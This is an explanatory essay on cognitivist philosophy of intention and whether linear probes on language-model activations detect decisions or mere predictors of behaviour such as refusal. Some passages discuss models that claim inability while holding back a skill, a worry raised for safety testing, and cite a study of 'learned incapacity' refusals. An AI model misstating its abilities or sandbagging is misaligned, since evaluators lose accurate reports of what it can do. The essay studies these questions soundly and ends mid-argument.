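# Cognitivist theories of intention and probes that predict what a model will do

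## Intentions, predictions and probes

An intention is the state of being set on doing something, such as finishing a book review this month or walking home by the shortest route. Cognitivism about intention is the view that this state involves believing that one will do the thing. The view can now be applied to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on a model's internal state and often predict, before the model writes a word, whether it will refuse a request, call a tool (such as web search) or give a certain answer. If believing that one will act is part or all of intending to act, a state that researchers can use to predict the action could be an intention. But it may only be good evidence of what the model will do, of the kind any well-placed observer could use.

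### Two ways to mean "I am going to fail this exam"

In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) uses "I am going to fail this exam" as an example of a statement that can express either a decision or a forecast. The difference lies in how the speaker would answer someone who asked why, and Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, gives an answer of each kind. One student says that he has failed every other exam in the class. This is evidence that he will fail this one too, so his statement is a forecast, or in Anscombe's phrase an "estimate of the future". A rebellious student says that she really wants to annoy her parents. This makes failing attractive to her but doesn't seem to be evidence about how the exam will go, so her statement expresses an intention.

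Anscombe distinguished intentions from predictions by the justification a speaker can offer, because she thought that an intuitive sense of the difference explained nothing and that looking inward for a special feeling of intending was useless. On her test, a statement about the future expresses an intention when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. Speaks separates three senses of the question. If someone says "They're serving french fries," the answer "That's what the sign said" gives evidence. If the lights go out, the answer that a fuse blew gives a cause. If a man walks out of a lecture, the answer that he needed more coffee gives his reason for acting, which is the sense that Anscombe's test uses.

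Subject matter alone does not distinguish the answers. Marušić and Schwenkler point out in *Intending is Believing* that the difficulty of an exam can support either statement. One student expects to fail because the exam is so hard, while another chooses to fail it for that reason, perhaps to prove a point. Speaks adds an awkward case, in which the rebellious student might answer, "Because I always do what I want." This looks like evidence that she will fail, but it is evidence only if she already intends to.

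The two attitudes also differ in how a person can respond to contrary evidence. Suppose the rebellious student learns that the exam is multiple choice and that almost everyone passes. She need not conclude that she will pass. She can take more care to pick wrong answers, or decide that annoying her parents isn't worth the effort. A student who merely expected to fail ought to change his mind once he accepts good evidence that he will pass. Marušić and Schwenkler, who hold that an intention is itself a belief, think the difference lies in how a person holds the belief, and allow that what she believes can be the same in both cases.

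Wanting is a third attitude, easily confused with intending. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), philosophers broadly agree that anyone who intends to do something wants to do it, at least in the thin sense of being moved towards it. Even a person who acts reluctantly, out of duty, wants to act in that sense. But people can want to do something without intending to do it. The student may want both to annoy her parents and to get a place at university for months without settling anything. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, even her strongest desire is not an intention until she commits herself. Once she has, she tends not to reconsider and to plan around her decision. For example, she stops revising and does not sign up for a course that requires a pass.

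Philosophers now call the difference between intending and forecasting a difference in "direction of fit". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains this with another of Anscombe's examples, in which a detective follows a shopper and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the shopper changes the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective must change the list. An intention relates to the world as the shopper's list does to the basket, and a forecast as the detective's list does.

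The idea of direction of fit is easier to grasp than to define. In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) argue against the proposal that a belief tends to disappear when things appear otherwise, whereas a desire tends to endure. They describe a fair-weather fan who stops wanting her team to win as soon as it starts losing, and a man who still believes it will not rain as he watches black clouds approach. Whether a state survives contrary appearances is therefore an unreliable guide to whether it is a belief or a desire, in people or anything else.

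### What a model computes before its first word

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In English most tokens correspond to words, but Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) includes a German sentence whose 12 words become 27 tokens. In another of the book's examples, the model receives "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. The system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete.

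The standard design for such a model is the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in an earlier draft of the same textbook. The model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The original 2017 transformer used 512 numbers per token, and current models use thousands. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. At each layer, the model computes an update for each position by combining the vector at that position with information from earlier positions. It adds this update to the running total from the layers below, which researchers call the residual stream. An activation is the vector at a particular layer and position.

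Information flows only from left to right. Take the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired." The activations at "it" can depend on "chicken" and "road" but not on "tired", so the text up to that point does not determine which of the two "it" refers to. If the sentence had ended "too wide", the activations at "it" would have been the same.

The last position of the prompt is therefore the only one where the activations can draw on the entire prompt. The model also computes the first token of its answer from this position. It multiplies the vector from the top layer by a matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Someone who inspects the activations here sees how the model has processed the prompt before any part of the answer exists. For a given model, the prompt alone determines these activations, so whatever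 they reveal about the coming answer follows, in principle, from the prompt and the model's weights, although an outside observer may have no practical way to work it out.

### The probe

Linear probes began in image recognition. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trace them to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who trained simple classifiers on the activations of two image networks to predict what a picture showed. A probe for a language model's behaviour works the same way. It is separate from the model and very small beside it, and in its commonest form it is a single formula:

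p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. Multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding the results gives the weighted sum w·h. The constant b shifts this sum up or down. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, and p is the estimated probability that the model will show the behaviour, such as declining to answer. For example, let h be (2, −1, 0.5), w be (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b be −0.5. The weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, adding b gives 0.6, and p is about 0.65.

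The probe's weights come from the model's past behaviour. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) ran Llama 3.1-8B on large sets of prompts and saved the activation at the last prompt token from layer 18 of 32. They then let the model finish its response and labelled each prompt by what the model did. To study refusal, they used a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions and prompted the model to reason aloud before answering or refusing. Each prompt yields an activation h and a label y, where y is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it answered.

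Logistic regression, the usual fitting method, then chooses w and b to make p high where y is 1 and low where y is 0. It does this by minimising the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the training prompts, usually with a penalty on large weights. This expression is large for a confident wrong estimate and near zero for a confident right one. The language model does not change during this process. Once w and b are fixed, the researchers test the probe on prompts they did not use for fitting.

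The labels record only what the model did. The fitting method gives weight to whatever in the activations correlated with refusing in the training prompts, which might be a commitment to refuse, the topic of the question or some quirk of its wording. To reduce the risk that a probe detects only topic or wording, Bajwa and Poesio base their conclusions on test data that differ in kind from the training data. Some risk remains, because both sets can share a quirk.

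Probes are often scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen case of the behaviour a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Steering means adding a chosen direction, often the probe's w, to the model's activations while it runs, to see whether its behaviour changes.

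### A decision to decline, or a sign of it

Suppose a user asks a model for the home address of a named private citizen. A probe at the last position of the prompt gives a probability of 0.93 that the model will decline, and the model does decline. Has the probe detected a decision to decline, or a sign that predicts declining?

The figure of 0.93 is the probe builders' estimate of what the model will do, based on data in which activations like this one mostly came before a refusal. The probe's accuracy alone cannot show whether the state it detects inside the model is an intention. In the exam case, a teacher who knows both students could correctly predict that both will fail, one from a record of poor marks and the other from an overheard remark about parents, even though only one of them has decided to fail.

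A decision is an excellent predictor of what someone will do, so a probe that predicts a model's behavior may have detected a decision. But the activation might reflect only that the prompt asks for personal details, a request this model usually declines, or it might reflect the likely wording of the reply. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a probe of the second sort on the small model Qwen3-1.7B, whose refusals nearly all began with the same stock phrase about its knowledge cutoff. The probe had picked up the phrase the model was about to write, but a model can open with such a phrase and still answer.

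Anyone who has to deal with the refusal needs to know whether the model lacks the address or has it and is set on withholding it. Access to a directory would change the outcome only in the first case. In the second, changing it would take new instructions or further training, and there may be good reasons to leave things as they are. The distinction matters more in safety testing. An evaluator who asks a model to plan a cyberattack and gets the reply "I can't do that" may be somewhat reassured if the model really lacks the skill. The reply is much less reassuring if the model has the skill and is holding it back, because another user may find a prompt that gets past the refusal.

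A model's own wording does not settle whether it is unable to comply with a request or is avoiding it. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) examines conversations in which a model refused by saying it was incapable, with phrases such as "this is not functionally possible". The paper concludes that the refusals came from selective avoidance in line with policy, not from a lack of information. It infers this from patterns in dialogue, without access to the model's internal states, so the patterns may have another explanation.

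Internal access is of limited help if the probe's only label is "declined". *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals that stem from missing knowledge with refusals on safety grounds. It reports that the two kinds share a dominant direction in the activations, and that each also has features of its own. A high score along the shared direction would indicate that a refusal was likely, but not which kind.

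Inability doesn't rule out a decision either. A model that lacks the address can still make one up, as language models often do, so it has other options besides declining. Not having the address explains why the model can't give the true one, but not why it declined instead of inventing one. By contrast, if the student with the poor marks has no chance of passing, failing is not up to him, and he can only forecast it.

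## Choosing a cognitivist theory and stating what it requires

Whether the probe in the address example has found a decision to decline depends on what a decision is, and cognitivists disagree about that. According to weak cognitivism, anyone who intends to do something believes that they will do it, but the intention and the belief are separate states. According to strong cognitivism, the intention is itself a special kind of belief. A researcher who located the belief inside a model would have found a state that accompanies the intention if weak cognitivism is true, and possibly the intention itself if strong cognitivism is true.

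The student with the poor marks believes that he will fail the exam but does not intend to, so a strong cognitivist who calls an intention a belief "of a special kind" has to explain what distinguishes it from a belief like his. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is unclear whether anyone has ever held that intending is nothing more than believing. Cognitivists add a condition about where the belief comes from, what it causes, or what other state must accompany it.

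### Why intending might involve believing

People usually announce an intention by stating what they will do. Someone who has decided to go to Peter's party says "I will go to Peter's party," the same sentence they would use to state a belief about where they will be. Marušić and Schwenkler take this as evidence that the sentence expresses a single state. In 1971 H. P. Grice noticed that it is peculiar to say "I intend to do it, but I might not do it." David Velleman, another cognitivist, adds that "I am going to do it, but I don't believe that I will" has the same fault as "It is raining, but I don't believe it." Either sentence could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert either one.

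Donald Davidson suspected that such sentences prove less than they seem to. Anyone who sincerely asserts something must believe it, so the belief may be required for saying "I will" rather than for intending to act. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that people would then have no way to express an intention, because whenever they tried they would express a related belief instead. They treat "I intend to go" as a hedge, much as "I believe it's raining" usually signals that the speaker isn't sure. In *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, Brunero makes the simpler objection that "I will" isn't always the natural thing to say. A golfer facing a difficult putt is more likely to say "I am going to try to make it," and can add "but I don't believe that I will" without sounding odd. So the argument works better for confident intentions than for doubtful ones. It is also poor evidence about language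 models, which learned to write "I will" from human text and could do so whatever their internal states.

Planning offers better support for cognitivism. Suppose Petra intends to spend part of February in Paris. She will arrange to meet friends there and book a cycling trip to Versailles, not one on Long Island. Marušić and Schwenkler find this easy to understand if she believes she will be in Paris, and puzzling if she regards the question as open. Merely wanting to go would not commit her to any such plans. Velleman makes a similar point about other people's plans when he asks why anyone should count on his being in Chicago if he is agnostic about whether he will be there.

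*Planning on a Prior Intention* (Alonso 2020) separates two claims in Velleman's argument. The first is that people base later plans on the belief that they will carry out an earlier intention. A man who intends to spend the weekend in Chicago can plan to see a basketball game there on Saturday because he believes he will be in town. The second is that this belief is part of the intention. Someone could accept that planning needs the belief and still deny that every intention contains it. Alonso goes further and argues that planning needs reliance rather than belief.

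People also plan around intentions that they don't expect to succeed. In Brunero's example, a basketball player who sees a teammate shoot moves into position for the rebound, which would be strange if he assumed that the shot was going in. Robert Audi's theory says that intending requires only the belief that success is more likely than not. This seems to fit such cases better than a theory that requires the belief that one will succeed.

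Another argument starts from the fact that intentions have to fit together. There is nothing irrational about wanting to smoke and also wanting not to, but there is something irrational about intending both. Brunero sets out how a cognitivist could explain this, in steps that come to the following:

1. Anyone who intends to do X believes that they will do X.
2. Anyone who intends not to do X believes that they will not do X.
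3. It is irrational to believe something and also to believe its negation.
4. So it is irrational to intend to do X and also to intend not to do X.

The cognitivist needs no separate rule for intentions, because the rule for beliefs already covers them. The same reasoning applies to a traveller who intends to fly to New York this afternoon and also intends to fly to San Francisco this afternoon, knowing that she can't do both.

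Brunero doubts that the demand for consistency depends on belief in this way. Suppose a farmer grows five kinds of fruit and brings a random four to market each day. Each kind has a 4 in 5 chance of being there, so a shopper who knows this can believe of each one that she will probably buy it. These five beliefs are consistent with each other and with only four kinds arriving. Yet she would be irrational if she intended to buy each of the five. So even if intending required only Audi's weaker belief, intentions would still have to be consistent, and the requirement that beliefs be consistent would not explain why.

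That leaves the demand without an explanation. Brunero concedes that finding one is hard, but Marušić and Schwenkler offer one. A person can imagine rain while believing it is sunny, because imagining something false is not a mistake. They argue that if intentions must be consistent with beliefs, truth must be the standard for both, as it would be if intentions were beliefs.

Agents also seem to know what they are doing without watching themselves do it. Anscombe called this "knowledge without observation". Kieran Setiya gives the example of a man whose humming of Beethoven's Ninth is driving his wife crazy. If he doesn't know that, he isn't driving her crazy intentionally. Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, applies the point to the future. A friend asks a woman who is about to open a door why she is going to let the cat out. If she didn't know there was a cat, she was going to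 let it out but did not intend to.

People also reach such knowledge in a distinctive way. Marušić and Schwenkler describe Daniel, whose friend asks whether he will be at a wedding because she is thinking of sharing a hotel room. Daniel considers whether he would enjoy it, what it would cost and whether he has an obligation to go, and then he tells her whether he will be there. He doesn't look up how often he has attended weddings. If his decision and his belief were separate, he would seem to have to infer "I will go" from "I have decided to go", using evidence that his decisions usually lead to action. Sarah Paul, a noncognitivist, thinks that people do make this inference. Marušić and Schwenkler think it simpler to say that Daniel's decision is his belief about what he will do.

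Levy (2018), in *Why Cognitivism?*, finds none of the arguments from speech, planning and self-knowledge compelling. Marušić and Schwenkler argue only that strong cognitivism is the best explanation of the facts, and Hauthaler (2023), in *Strong cognitivist weaknesses*, disputes even that. The cases of the humming and the cat give good reason to think that intending requires some awareness of what one is doing or about to do. The argument for identifying intention with belief is weaker, since a belief that regularly accompanied an intention would account for most of the same facts.

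### Believing something in order to make it true

If Daniel's answer to his friend expresses a belief, the belief is unusual, because he did not base it on evidence that he would go. Believing something without evidence is normally a fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Grice complained that a theory of this kind would make deciding "a case of licensed wishful thinking".

Velleman answers that a person can accept something as true either to reflect the truth or to create it. Clark illustrates the difference with Maggie Fitzgerald, a fictional boxer who has never lasted a full three rounds against her next opponent. If she concludes from this record that she will go down in the third round, she is trying to reflect the truth, and her belief is theoretical. If a gambler offers her money to lose in the third round and she decides that the money is worth it, she reaches the same conclusion,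 but her belief is practical because she aims to make it true.

Clark calls Maggie's decision a belief, which may seem a stretch, and defends the word with a definition: to believe something is to represent it as true in such a way that one is in error if it is false. Assuming something for the sake of argument doesn't count, because a person who makes an assumption isn't in error when it turns out false. Maggie, by contrast, would be in error if she stayed on her feet, because she has answered yes to the question of whether she will go down in the third round. When a practical belief like hers is wrong, the believer has failed to make it true, whereas a theoretical belief is wrong because the believer has failed to register how things are.

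This differs from wishful thinking because Maggie's reasons, such as paying for her mother's prescriptions, are reasons to go down in the third round, not reasons to believe that she will. By contrast, a patient might believe that she will recover because she is counting on the belief to work like a placebo. Clark classes the patient's belief as theoretical, since she is still trying to get right what will happen. Marušić and Schwenkler likewise deny that the benefits of holding a belief are a good reason to hold it.

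Someone forming a practical belief still needs evidence. In an example from Marušić and Schwenkler, Jack is considering going to the cinema and needs to know whether the film is showing and whether he can get there on time. He uses these facts to decide whether to go, whereas an observer would use them to predict whether he will.

Cognitivists disagree about what entitles a person to a practical belief. Gilbert Harman and Velleman think it is enough to know that the belief will be true once one has formed it, because forming the belief supplies the evidence for it. Critics reply that this would also permit leaps of faith. A man with no evidence that he can jump a wide chasm would be entitled to believe that he will clear it, provided he knew that believing it would make him succeed. Setiya appeals to know-how instead, and suggests that people who know how to perform an action may not need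 prior evidence that they will perform it. Marušić, in his own work, requires only that they know the action is up to them.

A practical belief need not be hidden from outsiders. The gambler who knows that Maggie has taken the bribe can predict that she will fall, and falling is still her decision. Similarly, the prompt and the weights fix a model's activations, and someone could in principle calculate its answer from them, but this doesn't show that the model lacks practical beliefs.

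### What each version adds to the belief

Grice's own theory does not use practical belief. As Clark describes it, a person who intends an action is in a state of "willing" it, which falls short of intending, and infers from this that she will do it. The theory requires this inference because someone can will something and believe it will happen without intending it. For example, a child may will to get sick so that he can miss school, and believe that he will get sick because his throat is scratchy and his muscles ache. He doesn't intend to get sick, because he bases his belief on his symptoms and not on his willing.

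Clark's counterexample is an employee who would love to scold her badly behaved boss but doesn't intend to, because she needs the job. She knows her temper, though, and concludes from the strength of the urge that sooner or later she will. She meets all of Grice's conditions, since she wants to scold the boss, believes that she will, and infers that belief from her desire. But she only predicts the scolding and doesn't intend it. A language model that could predict its own refusals from its tendencies would be in the same position.

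The Stanford Encyclopedia identifies another weakness in theories like Grice's. In these theories, the belief only reflects what a desire is already bringing about and plays no part in producing the action. If so, belief would be a side effect of intending and would reveal little about what intention is.

Harman's theory changed on this point. Marušić and Schwenkler group him with Grice among those who hold that intending includes or requires the belief but is not identical with it. In 1976 he described intentions as conclusions of practical reasoning, so the belief had to come from such reasoning. But people seem able to intend things spontaneously, for no particular reason. By 1986 he had turned from the belief's origin to its function, describing an intention as a belief about what one is doing or will do that can guide and motivate the action. Setiya's theory is of the same kind.

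Velleman proposed a more specific mechanism in 1989. On his theory, an intention is an expectation that makes itself come true, is motivated by a desire for it to come true, and represents itself as working this way. He thought that expecting to act leads people to act because they have a general desire for self-knowledge, which they satisfy by doing what they expected. He later replaced this desire with an aim that operates below the level of the person. Michael Bratman objected that either mechanism would work on too many expectations. A man who believes he is about to trip over a step, or mispronounce a word, would be just as strongly motivated to do it.

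Language models make Bratman's objection more pressing. A model's probabilities for the next token help cause that token, since the system picks a token according to them. If a forecast only had to cause its own truth to count as an intention, then a high probability for a comma would be an intention to write a comma. Velleman's definition requires more, but anyone who applies it to a model has to show that the model meets the other requirements too.

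On Marušić and Schwenkler's version, a belief that one will do something is an intention if and only if one holds it because the action seems worth doing, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. One need not have deliberated consciously, as long as the question "Why?" makes sense as a request for the point of the action, even if the answer is "For no reason."

This account separates what people intend from what they merely foresee. Petra believes that she will fly to Paris and that flying there will contribute to global warming. Both beliefs are about her own conduct, and she may be equally sure of them. But she believes she will fly because the trip seems worthwhile, and she believes she will contribute to warming because she has evidence of what aircraft do. The pollution also isn't a means of getting to Paris, as buying a ticket is. So a model's belief about its own behaviour,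 even about something it is doing on purpose, could be accurate without being an intention to bring about what the model believes will happen.

Clark agrees that intending requires a practical belief, but denies that the belief is part of the intention. He compares the intention to a planet, which must orbit a star to count as a planet even though the star is not part of it. In his view, the intention itself is a state of being on course to act. A tree can be going to fall over in this sense even if someone takes it down first. The state counts as an intention only when the agent also has the practical belief.

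Clark's main argument against strong cognitivism uses a case from Paul. Anna Karenina thinks over the damage that her affair is doing to her reputation and her children, and decides to end it. If someone asks, she answers sincerely that she will. But her passion for her lover and her loathing of her husband are so strong that she will never try. According to Clark, Anna believes that she will end the affair, and holds this belief in the practical way, but she doesn't intend to end it. If he is right, even a practical belief that you will do something is not enough for intending to do it.

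Schwenkler, in *Intention as Belief*, answers that Anna's belief is exactly as weak as her intention. When the moment comes, she realises that she isn't going to end it, though she has found no new evidence or new reasons to carry on. This suggests that she never firmly believed she would end it. Someone who predicts a win for his favourite team but won't bet on it has a similarly weak belief. Schwenkler also gives a counterexample to Clark's theory. Suppose you decide to go to the beach, not knowing that the only bridge has long been closed. You intend to go, but it is hard to accept that you were ever going to get there.

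Schwenkler's reading of Anna's case is better if believing something already includes a readiness to act on it, and Clark's is better if a belief can be sincere and settled without influencing behaviour. Either way, the case is a reason not to treat an internal representation of "I will decline" as an intention before checking whether it influences what the model does.

Two more cases about Maggie help specify that influence. In the first, Schwenkler imagines that she accepts the bribe but is going to lose her nerve, and that she will go down in the third round anyway because she isn't good enough to stay up. She has the practical belief and is going to fall, but she doesn't really intend to, because the reasons behind her belief aren't the reasons she is going to fall. In the second, thinking about the bribe makes her so nervous that she fights badly and goes down. Her reasons do cause the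 fall, but not in the right way. Schwenkler concludes that Maggie really intends to fall only if her own thought about what she will do and why is what makes her set to do it, and this is no accident.

The best standard for judging a probe combines Marušić and Schwenkler's account of where the belief comes from with Setiya's account of what it does. A state that met this standard would be an intention according to strong cognitivism. According to Clark, it would be the belief that an intention requires, and the model would very probably be on course to act as well. The standard is strict, because a model could fail to meet it and still have an intention according to a theory that requires only the right causal role.

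### Four conditions for a state inside a model

Every version requires a belief about the agent's own action. In the address example, the state the probe reads would have to represent that the model itself will decline, so that the model would be mistaken if it then answered. A representation of the request as one for private information doesn't qualify, because it isn't about what the model will do. Neither does a representation of how assistants usually reply to such requests.

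The state must also carry a result that the model has worked out from the prompt, not just a record of what the prompt contained. An intention settles what one is going to do, whereas the prompt only supplies material for settling it. If the probe responds to a request for a home address, it has found a consideration that may lead to a refusal, or merely a topic that went along with refusals in the probe's training data. Cognitivists don't list this condition, since nobody is likely to confuse a person's decision with the letter she was answering, but the confusion is easy with a probe. The condition can't require the state to contain information from outside the prompt and the weights, because these determine everything in the activations.

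Next, the state must produce the action. Velleman, Setiya and the later Harman build this into their definitions. Grice's theory doesn't, which is why the belief in it seems to play no part in bringing the action about. A state that predicted every refusal but affected none of them would resemble the employee's forecast of her own outburst. Affecting the output isn't quite enough, because a state could do that by a route as accidental as Maggie's nerves.

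Finally, the state must rest on reasons for acting. If a model's belief that it will decline a request rested on how often it declines such requests, the belief would be theoretical, an "estimate of the future" in Anscombe's phrase. To be practical, the belief would have to rest on something that seems to favour declining, such as the risk to the person who lives at the address. This condition is the most disputed of the four. Setiya and the later Harman define intention by its causal role, and Clark requires only the kind of answer one might reach by weighing advantages, whether or not one has weighed any.

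A missing belief would count against an intention on all of these versions, weak or strong. A probe's failure to find the belief is weaker evidence, since the model might encode it in a form that a weighted sum of activations can't detect. The table below assumes that researchers have found a real belief about the model's own action and have ruled out that the probe is only detecting a trace of the prompt.

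| Version | What intending takes | What finding the belief would establish | What researchers would still have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grice | Willing the action, and inferring from this that one will do it | A necessary condition only | That the model is in a state of willing, and infers the belief from it |
| Harman (1976) | A belief that is a conclusion of practical reasoning | A necessary condition, and more if the belief has this origin | That practical reasoning led to the belief |
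| Velleman | An expectation that brings about its own truth, held out of a desire for it to come true | An intention, if the expectation works in this way | That the expectation produces the action, and that something plays the part of the desire |
| Setiya and Harman (1986) | A belief with the power to guide and motivate the action | An intention, if the belief has this causal role | That the belief produces the action, and not by accident |
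| Marušić and Schwenkler | A belief held because the action seems worth doing | An intention, if the belief has this ground | That the belief rests on reasons for acting and not on evidence about what the model tends to do |
| Clark | Being on course to act, together with a practical belief that one will | A necessary condition only, since the belief is no part of the intention | That the belief is practical, and that the model is on course to act |

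## Deciding how much should rest on cognitivism

Noncognitivists about intention think that people can intend to do something without believing that they will do it, which every version of cognitivism denies. If they are right, a model could intend to decline a request and have no belief about whether it will. How much weight a researcher should put on finding such a belief depends on some cases in which people seem to have the intention without the belief.

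### Intending without believing

Donald Davidson imagined a man who tries to make ten copies at once by writing on a stack of sheets with carbon paper between them. He presses hard but doubts that the impression is reaching the bottom sheet. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally without believing that he is. Michael Bratman described a cyclist who intends to stop later at the bookstore on her way home, but knows that once she starts pedalling she tends to ride straight home on autopilot. She has no belief either way about whether she will stop.

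Gilbert Harman replies that in such cases the person intends only to try. The copier believes that he is trying to make ten copies, so his intention and his belief match again. This reply is much less convincing for the cyclist. Richard Holton points out that nothing external prevents her from getting to the bookstore. The only obstacle is her own memory, and if she forgets about the store she won't even try to stop. As Levy points out in *Why Cognitivism?*, her doubt about whether she will stop is equally a doubt about whether she will try.

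Brunero argues that Harman's answer also undercuts the cognitivist's explanation of why people must plan coherently. Suppose a man sets out to lift a heavy log off his porch, unsure whether he can. He thinks he will lift it only if he bends his knees, but he doesn't intend to bend them. He is clearly making a mistake. But if he intends only to try to lift the log, he is making no mistake, because he can try with straight legs. David Velleman suggests instead that "intend" has two senses, one for plans whose outcome the agent regards as settled and one for goals the agent merely pursues, and that only plans require belief. Brunero replies that the man with straight legs is making the same mistake even if lifting the log is only his goal.

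Another reply appeals to partial belief. Kieran Setiya suggests that forming an intention may only make a person more confident of acting than she would otherwise have been. The cyclist might give herself a 40% chance of stopping, for example, instead of the 5% she would have given without a decision. This fits both cases, but Levy objects that it gives up most of what made cognitivism interesting. Cognitivism's explanation of why intentions must be consistent, for instance, needs outright beliefs that can contradict each other. A rise in confidence would also be a poor sign of intention in a model, because mentioning a home address might produce one whether or not the model had decided anything.

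A third reply works well for the copier. Someone can be crossing the road even if a car is about to hit her, because "she is crossing" doesn't imply that she will reach the other side. Similarly, the copier may know that he is making ten copies while doubting that all ten will go through on the first try. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this strategy has difficulty explaining intentions for the future, and it doesn't help with the cyclist, who hasn't set off yet.

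The bookstore case is harder for cognitivists, and it is also closer to what probes study, because a probe at the end of the prompt reads a state that comes before the action. But far less time passes before a model writes its next word than before the cyclist reaches the bookstore, which leaves less time for forgetting.

### Believing without intending

Cases of belief without intention threaten only strong cognitivism, since weak cognitivism doesn't imply that believing you will do something is enough for intending it. Anscombe describes a man whose job is to pump water into the cistern of a house. In a version that the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, he carries on after realising that the water is poisoned. He believes that he will poison the people inside, and he arguably does so intentionally, but he doesn't intend to, since he is there for the pay.

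A strong cognitivist can answer by pointing to the grounds of the pumper's beliefs, as with Petra's flight and the warming it causes. He believes he will pump because pumping earns him money, but his belief that he will poison the household rests on evidence about the water. This reply succeeds, and the difference between intending something and only expecting it also shows in how people plan. In Brunero's example, a teacher intends to grade fairly and expects that this will hurt some students' feelings. If she thinks she can be fair only by hiding the names on the papers, she has to plan to hide them, but she doesn't have to plan to hurt anyone.

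*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) turns a similar thought into a test for AI systems. To a first approximation, a system intended an outcome if it would have behaved differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. In an example from *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), a user tells GPT-4 that they are having a heart attack, and GPT-4 tells them to call an ambulance. If it gives different advice once the user says that an ambulance is already coming, it intended to get the user to call one. By the same test, the man at the pump intends to fill the cistern, because he would stop if it were full. He doesn't intend the poisoning, because he would keep pumping for his pay even if the household had already drunk the poison.

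Cognitivists and noncognitivists can both use this test because it relies on the system's behaviour, not its beliefs. But, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge, their definition assumes that the system uses a causal model of its environment in a robustly optimal way, and it is unclear how far language models do.

A forecast of one's own weakness is harder for cognitivists to explain, because it can conflict with an intention. Anscombe's example is a prisoner who is as certain as he can be that he will break down under torture, but is determined not to. Cognitivists can say that his belief that he will break down is not an intention, because it rests on what he knows about pain and about himself. But he also intends not to break down, and if intending this requires believing that he won't, he has two contradictory beliefs.

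Brunero, who is not a cognitivist, suggests a reading that would help cognitivists. The prisoner may intend to hold out for as long as he can, and he may well believe that he will do that. The same reading suits a man hanging from a ledge who knows that his fingers will eventually give out. It suits a prisoner less well if he has resolved never to talk, and a cognitivist would have to say that he only hopes or wants not to.

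### Levy and Paul on the evidence for belief

The bookstore case matters more because the positive arguments for cognitivism are not strong. Levy examines three, the first of which is that people use "I am going to" to express both intentions and beliefs. But people also use it to express hopes and wishes. An unprepared student says "I'm going to pass the exam" to reassure himself, and a five-year-old announces that she is going to be prime minister. Nobody concludes from this that hoping or wishing involves belief. Levy adds that a speaker may express an intention directly, much as a wince expresses pain, without asserting anything about the future.

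Even if the speaker is asserting something, she may only be suggesting that she believes it, and she can take a suggestion back. A climber can say, without sounding odd, that she intends to scale a mountain but suspects she might not make it. This helps Levy less than it seems to, because the cognitivist's argument was about sentences like "I am going to scale this mountain, but I don't believe I'll make it," which still sound odd. Levy thinks they sound odd because the listener hears the first half as a forecast, which is possible but hard to prove.

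Levy has a simpler answer to the argument from planning. Velleman's friends can count on him to be in Chicago because he told them he would be, whatever his intention involves. To make his own plans, at least tentative ones, he only needs to think there is a reasonable chance he will be there.

The third argument starts from people's knowledge of their own actions. Levy allows that people may know what they are doing without observing it, but thinks this is because "doing" applies so loosely. A man reading the newspaper on his couch can be making bread if he is waiting for the dough to rise. A woman who picks up a chamomile teabag by mistake is still making breakfast tea if she notices and swaps it. "Will do" applies less loosely. Someone who intends to visit a particular café when she is next in Paris may forget or change her mind, so she hardly knows that she will go. Cognitivists explain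 both kinds of knowledge by the same sort of belief, so they end up explaining knowledge of the future that people often don't have.

Cognitivists could retreat to the claim that only intentions in action involve belief. Levy thinks this would be arbitrary. Cognitivism would also no longer apply to a state that a probe finds before the model has written anything. Levy concludes that philosophers should suspend judgement about cognitivism, not that it is false.

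According to Sarah Paul, Daniel infers that he will be at the wedding from his decision to go. Her account explains the bookstore case well. The cyclist knows what she has decided, but she doesn't conclude that she will do it because she has a record of forgetting. The account's main weakness is that people don't seem to notice themselves making any inference when they say what they are going to do.

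If Paul's account held for a model, the model would have a decision and sometimes also a belief inferred from it. A probe trained on the model's behaviour could detect either. The belief would come after the decision, so altering the belief might not change the action.

### Consistent beliefs and coherent plans

Cognitivists also hope to explain why people must intend the means to their ends. Suppose a traveller intends to fly to New York this afternoon and thinks she will get there only if she intends to buy a ticket, but she doesn't intend to buy one. The cognitivist's explanation, as Brunero reconstructs it, runs as follows:

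1. She intends to go to New York, so she believes that she will be there.
2. She believes that she will be there only if she intends to buy a ticket.
3. Rationality requires people to accept what follows from their beliefs, or else to revise them.
4. So she must come to believe that she intends to buy a ticket, or give up one of the first two beliefs.

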